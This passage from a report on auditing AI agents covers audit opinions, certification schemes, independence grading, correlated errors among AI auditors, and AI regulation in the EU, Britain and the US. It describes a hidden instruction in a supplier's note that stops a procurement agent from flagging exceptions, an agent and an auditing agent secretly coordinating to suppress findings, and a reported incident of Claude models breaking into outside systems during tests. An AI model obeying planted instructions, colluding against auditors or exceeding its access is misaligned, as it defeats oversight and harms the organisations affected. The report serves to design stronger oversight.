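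Firms other than accountants may use ISAE 3000 if they meet equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. Buyers should be wary of a report described as prepared "by reference to" the standard, because IAASB warns that the phrase may mislead readers. External auditors of the company's accounts follow separate standards, and IAASB scheduled webinars for September and October 2026 on proposals to revise three of them.

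### Wording for three opinions

A full report also describes the work, the criteria and each side's responsibilities. The opinion itself can be short. If the company had found 46 of the 50 wrong payments in time, and the missing approval times had turned up elsewhere, the auditor could give a clean opinion:

> In our opinion, the company's statement about version 4.3 of its invoice agent for April 1 to June 30 is correct in all material respects under the criteria in Appendix A. We give reasonable assurance on the bounds, controls and detection the statement describes. We give no opinion on other versions, on later periods or on how the agent will handle any particular invoice.

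With only 36 found, the opinion would be qualified:

> In our opinion, the company's statement is correct in all material respects, except for its claim that it finds at least 90% of wrong payments within 30 days. We identified 50 wrong payments, and the company had found 36 of them (72%) within that time.

If much of the evidence were missing, the auditor would refuse to give one:

> The company could not provide traces for April 1 to May 20, and we found no other reliable record of the agent's work in those weeks. Because the missing evidence could affect every part of the statement, we give no opinion on the statement.

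When an auditor refuses to give an opinion, it means that nobody outside the company could establish whether the agent worked, not that the agent failed. The board should want to know why the records were missing.

### When an opinion lapses

An audit opinion covering April to June still applies to those months, but readers no longer have reason to rely on it for the agent the company runs now. The IAASB notes that a past evaluation of controls may not apply to later periods, because conditions change and people may follow procedures less carefully. Khan and colleagues use the term "static guardrail problem" for the assumption that a system certified as responsible will stay responsible.

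The auditor and the company can agree in advance which changes matter:

| Change after June 30 | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|
| An engineer corrects a spelling mistake in an email template | None |
| The vendor replaces the model, even under the same name | Lapses for results that depend on the model; someone must confirm that the payment limits still apply |
| Someone rewrites the instructions on when to pay or refer | Lapses for the agent's decisions |
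| The agent gets a new tool or wider permissions | Lapses until an auditor has examined what the agent can now do |
| The company changes its payment system | Lapses for the bounds |
| The company buys a subsidiary | Does not extend to the subsidiary's invoices |
| Someone discovers that an engineer altered the traces for May | The original opinion may itself be wrong |

In the last case, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to respond to facts that might have changed the report.

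The agent changed twice in March. At that rate it would change 24 times a year, so an annual opinion on one version would soon be out of date. The company could instead ask for an opinion on how it handles changes, for example on a claim that every version passed a stated set of tests before going live. This opinion would cover every version in the period, but it would be only as useful as the tests.

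### Continuous auditing and management's monitoring

More frequent audits are another way to deal with constant change. In continuous auditing, internal auditors use software to examine transactions or controls throughout the year. People easily confuse this with continuous monitoring, because management can use the same software. The IIA defines continuous monitoring as management's ongoing review of whether its controls work, and suggests coordinating it with the auditors' programme.

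GRC Report's *The Idea of Continuous Assurance* argues that an auditor who checks every transaction all year is doing management's job, because finding wrong payments is a control that management should operate. It also argues, fairly, that such work tests the data and not the controls. If the records show no unapproved payment above £10,000, the block on such payments may have worked, or the agent may never have tried to make one.

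The objection is strongest against permanent checks. An auditor who runs the 120,000-payment comparison once gets good evidence about that quarter's payments. But if internal audit ran it every night and the accounts department came to depend on it, internal audit would be operating a control that it later had to judge. It would be better for the accounts department to take over the program, run it nightly and recover the money. Internal audit could then check each month that the program ran, that nobody had weakened its rules and that staff had dealt with what it found.

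### Certificates and who profits from them

A company can also be certified against a published standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how the company manages AI, not how a particular agent performs. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. According to iTeh Standards, the rules cover impartiality, conflicts of interest, auditors' competence and how to plan and carry out the audit. BSI, Britain's national standards body, published the British editions of both standards and also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, so it stands to gain if more companies want certificates.

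The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to certify agents themselves. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas, with yearly audits and quarterly technical tests. Testers attack the agent and look for prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls, which addresses some of what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate leaves out.

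The vendor seeking the certificate has a lot of control over what it covers. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. It also chooses and pays the auditor. A company buying a certified invoice agent should therefore ask which model version and tools the audit covered, and whether it covered payments. Zeltser also advises asking for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

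The most contentious part is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC's team also helps companies fix gaps before testing them. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

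AIUC's founders reply that a careless certificate would cost them money, because they would have to pay for the agent's failures. In Fortune (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist points to independent crash testing, which car insurers helped to establish: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". The argument has some force, but it depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears and whether its policies cover the failures buyers care about. The insurance also gives AIUC no reason to look for harms it doesn't insure.

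| Scheme | What the customer gets | Who profits |
|---|---|---|
| ISAE 3000 report | An opinion on a specific statement | The audit firm, usually paid by the company it examines |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certificate for the management system | Certifiers and sellers of the standard |
| IIA framework | Guidance and questionnaires, but no certificate | The IIA, which keeps some tools for paying members |
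| AIUC-1 | A certificate for an agent, and access to insurance | AIUC, and auditors such as Schellman and BSI |

Schellman, the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and promotes the two as complementary. They cover different things, but Schellman earns more from a customer that buys both. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* promotes the scheme as "credible, independent evidence". A badge on a vendor's website is weak evidence without the underlying report. Under ISAE 3000, auditors may use a symbol to convey their conclusion only if a written report is also readily available.

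### Compliance audits and safety cases

A compliance audit establishes whether a company met stated criteria. It can find that a clerk approved every payment above £10,000, but it does not assess whether £10,000 is a sensible threshold. A safety case addresses that kind of question. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The operator normally writes it, and a regulator or an independent reviewer tries to find its weaknesses. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, following the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people.

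A safety case for the invoice agent might start with the claim that no single failure can cost more than £500,000. The argument for this claim would combine the cap on unapproved payments with the half hour staff have to notice a fault and stop the agent. The evidence would be tests of the cap, staff response times to alerts, and drills in which staff stopped the agent.

Writing the argument down makes it easier to challenge. A reviewer might notice that the cap and the stopping procedure both depend on the payment system, so one fault there could disable both. The cap also doesn't stop slow fraud, so the company would have to add a daily limit or narrow the claim to sudden failures. A compliance audit might miss both problems, because every control could be working as the company's rules require.

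The weakness of a safety case is that its author usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed serious dangers.

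The two methods work well together. The operator makes the argument, and an auditor checks the facts in it, such as whether the drills took place and how long they took. The auditor can also report gaps in the reasoning. The board still decides whether a possible loss of £500,000 is acceptable.

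## How independent must the auditor be?

Auditors are independent, in the ordinary sense, if no financial interest or personal tie gives them a reason to favour the organisation they examine. Professional codes treat this as a yes-or-no question. An accountant who owns shares in a company or is married to its finance director can't audit it.

The organisation usually chooses its auditor and pays the fee. If the firm that audits the invented invoice agent charges £60,000 a year and hopes to keep the work for five years, a critical opinion puts up to £300,000 of income at risk. The firm's reputation gives it a reason to be strict, but a lenient opinion damages that reputation only if someone finds out it was lenient.

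AI adds problems that the codes don't cover. An auditor with no ties to the company may use a tool built on the same model as the agent, and so miss the same errors. The auditor may also rely on logs that the company could have edited.

### Grading independence

In September 2026 Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed that auditors should grade their independence instead of simply declaring it. They use three scales, each from 0 to 3:

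| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | Which AI components do auditor and agent share? | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the same version of the model | The company or its vendor, which controls the logs |
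| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody after the system made the record, though the vendor could have recorded something false |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI model, and the auditor has a separate route to the data | Only someone who can break into the secure hardware |

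Evidence scores 2 if the system signs each record and an outside party keeps a digital fingerprint of the log. Any later edit to the log will change its fingerprint. To score 3, the evidence also needs secure hardware that certifies which software produced the record.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints an auditor (3) who uses the agent's own model (0) to read the agent's account of itself (0), the audit gets 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved clean opinion needs to exploit only one weakness, so strength elsewhere can't make up for it. If a vendor won't disclose its components, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. The disclosure has to cover what was actually running. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off.

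The quarterly audit of the invoice agent would get a 2 for control, because the company hires and pays an outside firm. The firm's comparison program contains no AI model, so it could earn a 3 if it reads the bank's and warehouse's records directly rather than through the agent's connection. But the clerks' approval times earn a 1, because they exist only in logs that the company's own engineers could edit. The whole audit therefore gets a 1. The company could raise that score by paying an outside service to store a fingerprint of the logs every night, but not by hiring a more prestigious firm.

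### Why adding auditors may not help

Suppose an agent and an AI auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 1% of faults. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the 10% miss rate. With a correlation of 0.5, that share is 5.5%. The auditor, which catches 90% of all faults, would then catch only 45% of those the agent had missed.

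Adding auditors helps a company only up to a limit if their findings are correlated. The formula for effective sample size, which also applies to repeated tests of an agent, gives the value of n auditors as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their findings. With a correlation of 0.5, three auditors are worth 1.5 independent ones, nine are worth 1.8 and 99 are worth 1.98. The figure approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 here, but never reaches it, because each new auditor mostly repeats what the others have contributed.

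Using models from different vendors reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided the equivalent of about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring text, so the figure may not apply to audits. People also make correlated errors. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programs that people wrote separately from one specification failed together far more often than expected by chance.

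The limit of two applies to how much information the panel's average verdict carries, not to how many faults the whole panel will miss. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, showed that the same correlation between pairs of auditors can arise in different ways. If some faults escape every auditor that uses a certain model, nine auditors who each miss 10% of faults could all miss the same 4.6%. If faults merely vary in difficulty, all nine might miss only 0.9%. Tests on pairs can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would need to test panels of three or more. A hidden instruction that fools a whole model family would escape every auditor from that family, however many the panel included.

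### Auditing a procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their scales to an imagined procurement agent that matches orders, invoices and goods receipts and flags exceptions. They consider four faults:

- A supplier's note contains a hidden instruction that stops the agent from flagging an exception.
- A supplier's invoice arrives twice, the second time with different payee details.
- An operator edits the log of exceptions afterwards.
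- The agent and an auditing agent secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

In the simplest audit, the agent writes a monthly statement about its own exceptions. This audit scores 0 on every scale, because an agent that missed a duplicate invoice will not report it.

In a more conventional audit, the internal audit team has a second agent from the same model family repeat the matching from the vendor's logs. The hidden instruction will probably fool both agents, and the operator can still rewrite the logs, so the audit's grade remains 0.

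In the strongest of the three audits, an outside firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and an ordinary rule-based program. The program catches the duplicate, and the hidden instruction now has to work on two different models. The agents share neither a vendor nor a tool layer, which removes the obvious channel for coordinating. Secure hardware protects the records, so the operator can't edit the log unnoticed. The audit's grade is 2 because the company still hires and pays the firm.

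They then estimate how often each audit would find and report a fault that the agent had missed:

| Audit | Grades for control, components and evidence | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Edited log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, vendor's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
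| Internal team, separate components, secure hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, separate components, secure hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's appointee, separate components, vendor's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 5.9% figure for a conventional internal audit comes from a mathematical model with assumed values, not from observed audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that when a same-family auditing agent misses a fault, 90% of the time it does so for reasons it shares with the agent it audits. The auditing agent then catches only 9.9% of the faults that got past the first agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that the internal team reports 60% of what the auditing agent catches, which gives 5.9%. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The estimate also excludes faults the human auditors find themselves,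 so it is too low for a team that phones suppliers or reads invoices. A board shouldn't quote it as the success rate of internal audit.

The table's zeros are more reliable than its percentages, because no auditor can find an edit that left no trace. The ranking is also useful, because it shows that an internal team with separate tools does far better than an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family. If the auditor's models are more similar to the agent's than the table assumes, the internal team's worst result falls from 51.6% to 30.6%, still well above the outside firm's 8.9%.

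The overall grade can mislead, though. That internal team gets a 1 and would fail the minimum of 2 suggested for high-risk uses, yet in the model it ranks above an audit that scores 2 on every scale. Readers therefore need all three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe their minimums as placeholders until researchers plant faults in real agents and count how many the auditors find.

### An unaltered record can still be incomplete

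A high grade for evidence means that nobody could have changed a record unnoticed, but the record may still be incomplete. One company's software, for example, cut off web pages at its size limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want three facts stated for every record that an opinion relies on: whether the collection finished, which population the record came from, and what the collector left out and why. They keep these facts separate from the grade because a record can be complete without being secure against tampering, and vice versa.

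Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real gap of this kind. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. In July it disclosed three incidents in which the models had broken into other organisations' systems. The AI-run search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access, though nobody had altered the transcripts. Staff found the missed tests in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

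Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The coverage was much better, but the search would score poorly on shared components because Claude was reviewing transcripts of Claude. The outside reviewer had already helped before reading anything, because the company had to work out what material it held.

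The invoice agent's auditor should ask similar questions. Even a complete set of traces from the live agent would not include payments made by a trial copy that someone forgot to switch off. The auditor would find those payments when matching bank payments to traces.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work shows what an outside review can achieve when the company controls access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims that people did not intend). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after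 Anthropic commented.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

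A review this critical suggests that METR was willing to displease the company. But readers see only the reviews that a company allows, and the fact that the company didn't veto this one doesn't show whether it would have allowed a harsher one.

METR had much more access for two reports in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether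 its findings depended on it. With greater access, METR had better evidence, but readers were less able to check its conclusions.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

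Money is less of a problem here, because METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, although Anthropic could review and edit the summary. Gyges makes a stronger case about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks, but an AI company can ask its evaluators to leave, which a bank can't do with its supervisor. METR would therefore score below 3 for control even if Anthropic never paid it.

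### How much access does an auditor need?

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for companies that develop the most capable models. The dates in the table are their forecasts from January 2026:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What could still go undetected | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's responses and visible reasoning, and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
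| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals, test logs, decision records and staff across the company | Sophisticated fraud, or problems in areas the auditor didn't sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any decision | The most sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including computing hardware, with unannounced inspections | Very little, if the methods work | Possibly late 2027 |

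The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for developers of these models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, including METR and AIUC, and so might benefit if more companies commissioned audits.

METR's October review involved less access than level 1, because the reviewers read a document and did not test a model. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 came closer to level 1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and gave an interview, and METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days.

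Access alone doesn't make evidence trustworthy. Even if an auditor can read every log in the company, the evidence still scores only 1 if the company could have rewritten those logs. Companies also have good reasons to protect some secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest giving the board the full report and publishing a shorter one.

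When a company buys an invoice agent, its auditor needs full access to the company's own records and settings. Confirming that the agent's payment limit works doesn't require seeing inside the model. For claims about the model itself, such as how well it resists hidden instructions, the company will usually have to rely on an audit of the developer, and should ask how much access the developer's auditor had.

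Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science of auditing lags behind the discussion of it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so even a perfectly independent auditor would have to rely heavily on judgement. This applies less to an invoice agent, because two auditors can run the same test of a £10,000 limit and compare results.

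### Who should appoint and pay the auditor?

Ghanem and Al-Bander's model can't settle who should appoint and pay the auditor, because it assumes part of the answer. It takes as given that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, an outside firm 90% and a regulator's appointee 100%, but nobody has measured these rates.

A regulator's appointee has the least reason to please the company, but the regulator needs the staff and money to choose well. An insurer such as AIUC has a stake only in the losses it covers. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently explore other ways of paying auditors. In the meantime, they would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, impose waiting periods on people who move between AI companies and auditors, and require auditors to disclose financial relationships. They also propose a body that would supervise auditors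 and could withdraw their accreditation.

For the invoice agent, the company could remove much of the pressure at little cost. The audit committee could appoint the audit firm for a fixed three-year term and agree in advance a fee that doesn't depend on the firm's opinion. The finance director, who owns the agent, should have no say in the choice of firm. Most of the losses from this agent fall on the company, so its board has a good reason to want an honest audit. The board has less reason to want one when an agent mainly affects outsiders, such as job applicants, so there is a stronger case for letting someone else appoint the auditor.

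Stricter rules also shrink the supply of auditors. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, and a waiting period keeps them out of auditing for longer. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that auditors who would earn a 3 for control barely exist. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms combine their specialists and that the industry set up an accreditation scheme. An audit of the invoice agent needs an accountant, a programmer and a security specialist. That team is much easier to assemble than one that can examine a new model's training.

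### When may an AI audit an AI?

Some audits are too large for people alone. At one minute each, reading the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed would take about 153,000 hours, or a full year's work for 85 people. Jenkins and colleagues also expect that some systems will contain more interacting agents than a human analyst can reason about, so oversight may need AI.

Auditors have not yet shown that they measure the effects of automated tools well. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, a 2025 review by Britain's Financial Reporting Council found that none of the six largest UK audit firms formally monitored how these tools affected the quality of their audits.

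The auditor should grade the tool on the same three scales as the audit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of risks from its own models. Such a review may produce useful criticism, but it is self-review and would score 0 for control.

In the audit of the invoice agent, an AI tool could read the emails and odd cases that fixed rules can't settle, and a person should check what it reports. The tool also needs protection from hidden instructions, because it will read the same suppliers' documents as the agent. The audit firm should ask both vendors which models they use, since the two products may run on the same model. If they do, the auditor can still act on the errors the tool finds, but if it finds none, the auditor should treat that as weak evidence that the agent is working properly.

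## What can regulators require and supervise?

A regulator can tell an organisation which results to achieve or which procedures to follow, and then check whether it complied. Few laws mention AI agents. Most rules that bind a deployer cover either AI in general or an activity, such as lending or hiring, regardless of the technology used.

### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The EU's AI Act doesn't define an agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that legislators deliberately left out a definition so they wouldn't have to update the Act each time AI designs changed. An agent still meets the Act's definition of an AI system, and it can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. It may also be intended for one of the sensitive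 uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring of individuals and access to public benefits.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends more on its use than on its software. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens CVs as high-risk, but not an accounting agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payments, unless it also assesses creditworthiness. The invented invoice agent is therefore probably outside the high-risk rules, although data protection law still covers the personal data it handles. But the company could bring the agent under those rules without noticing if it asked it to rate clerks on how quickly and accurately they approve payments, because monitoring employees' performance is also in Annex III.

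A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. This exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

### What deployers owe, and when they become providers

Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer of a high-risk agent to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, check the quality of the data it feeds the agent, monitor the agent and keep its logs. If the deployer has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. An employer must also inform its workers before using such a system on them. Reed and colleagues point out that most of these are duties of care, which require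 the deployer to ensure that monitoring exists but not to guarantee that nobody will come to harm. They regard the duty to stop using a risky agent as absolute.

A provider must do much more, including maintaining a risk management system, preparing technical documentation and having the system assessed before it goes on the market. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes so.

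With agents, the change of purpose is the easiest to trigger. Suppose a manager at the invented company connects a general-purpose office agent to the recruitment inbox and asks it to shortlist ten applicants. The company has arguably given the agent a high-risk purpose and become its provider, even though nobody has changed any code. A policy that forbids this would help, but denying the agent access to the inbox would be more reliable.

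It is less clear what counts as a substantial modification. Under the Act, a change qualifies if it was outside the provider's original assessment and affects compliance or the system's purpose. But an agent's behaviour can shift as its memory fills up, without anyone deciding to modify it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This is a strict reading, but it gives providers a strong reason to record each agent's configuration.

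### A later timetable and unfinished standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for products. Accounts of this amendment give different adoption dates because it passed through several stages. Parliament voted on June 16, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council of the EU followed on June 29. The two institutions signed the text on July 8. The Official Journal published it on July 24, and it took effect on July 27.

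National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to treat the delay as a general pause. For example, every deployer must already take measures to improve its staff's understanding of AI, even if its systems are not high-risk. The amendment softened this duty, which previously required deployers to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The invented company must take these measures for the clerks who work with the invoice agent.

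The delay happened mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into specific steps, and a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply. Nannini and colleagues list seven main draft standards for high-risk systems. By early 2026, only one, on quality management, had completed its public consultation, and the other six were still working drafts. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of that year. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had also published no guidance specifically on agents.

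Systems already on the market get a further concession. A provider that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it makes a significant change to the design. This exemption may not last long for agents, because vendors may change them every few weeks. Buyers should ask which changes are likely to end it.

The amendment also changes who supervises AI agents. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most agents whose developer, or another company in the same group, makes the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other agents and remain responsible for outside deployers. A bank that uses a model developer's own agent could therefore be supervised by a national authority while the AI Office supervises the developer.

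### Results or procedures

Reed and colleagues criticise the AI Act for mostly prescribing procedures. A regulator can easily check that a company ran a test or filled in a document. Whether these steps make anyone safer depends on how well the legislators predicted what would go wrong.

European data protection law and British financial regulation instead require results, so a company gains little by arguing that its AI acted alone. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that it had not understood the model well. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because the authority had chosen to deploy the system and use its output.

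In practice, the two approaches are closer than they look. Reed and colleagues note that regulators publish guidance on how to achieve the required results, and often treat companies that followed it more leniently. Regulators also find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure, because no governance system can prevent every one. The resulting standard is stricter than reasonable care but well short of a guarantee.

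### Britain, Singapore and the United States

Britain has no general AI statute, so each regulator applies its existing powers to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial firms to achieve set outcomes and holds named senior managers personally responsible. Its earlier publications suggested that it would not accept an AI system's autonomy as an excuse. The FCA's Mills Review, a 2026 study of AI's long-term effects on retail finance, was less definite. It warned that regulators may be unable to identify who was responsible for an AI system's decision, and left the question to later reform.

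The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, has formal AI guidance only for systems that predate generative AI. In July, Reed and colleagues found that all the British regulators they examined were still researching or consulting on autonomous systems. Regulators have not yet published their expectations, so companies are reluctant to pay for safeguards that may not meet them.

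Britain can also regulate some suppliers directly. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability. A designated supplier has to assess itself every year, run scenario tests and rehearse its response to incidents. Reed and colleagues expect the major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026. Designation would help a bank if its model developer had an outage, but it wouldn't show the bank how often its agent makes mistakes.

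Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary, but in November 2025 its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, went further and proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions. The guidelines cover agents and would require firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate the risk of each.

The United States has no general federal law on agents. Its bank supervisors rely heavily on inspection, and the OCC has a guide for examiners on what to look for when a bank uses agents. A bank that ignores an examiner's findings risks formal enforcement, even though the guide isn't law.

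American states have passed narrower laws, mainly on chatbots and automated decisions, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The ones most relevant to agents include:

- California's rules on automated decisions. From January 1, 2027, businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring and lending, must notify the people affected and in many cases let them opt out.
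- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Large developers of the most capable models must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. It doesn't regulate ordinary deployers.
- Illinois's amendment to its Human Rights Act. Since January 1, 2026, employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate, and must tell workers and applicants when they use it in employment decisions.

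Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it the following year before it had taken effect.

None of these laws would do much to regulate the invoice agent, which makes decisions about companies' invoices. If the company used an agent to shortlist job applicants in Chicago and Los Angeles, it would face different rules in each city.

### The White House Accord

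The federal government has relied on promises from the developers of the most capable models. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump, usually called the White House Accord. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. The Accord has four parts: internal controls on the models, internal monitoring of those controls, independent audits, and review by a board committee.

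Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it and that Trump still opposes federal legislation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the Accord as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves questions about governance unanswered.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies agreed to several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

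| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

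The companies have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, which is awkward because an auditor needs criteria to audit against. Those standards are also internal to each company, so six auditors could each apply a different test. Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The commitment on the board committee is weaker still, because the companies have agreed only to "aim" for a meeting.

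Each company also chooses its own auditor. An outside firm that the company hires and pays scores at most 2 out of 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of who controls the auditor. The Accord doesn't guarantee auditors access to any particular evidence. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors too, because without them, firms that do the work properly could lose business to cheaper firms that don't. The author has an interest in such rules, but the problem is real, because a company that only needs to say it has an auditor has little reason to pay for a thorough one.

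Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. American law punishes companies that mislead consumers or investors, so a signatory that falsely announced it had completed an audit could be sued over the announcement. It would be harder to sue a signatory that had completed the audit it announced, even if the audit was weak.

The Accord does not directly help the company with the invoice agent. It might help indirectly if the auditors publish findings about the model the agent runs on, but the published deadlines do not include one for releasing those findings.

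### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has made bias audits compulsory for employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or employees for promotion. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, they must get an independent audit of the tool every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose it selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 28% divided by 40%, or 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination. But the New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

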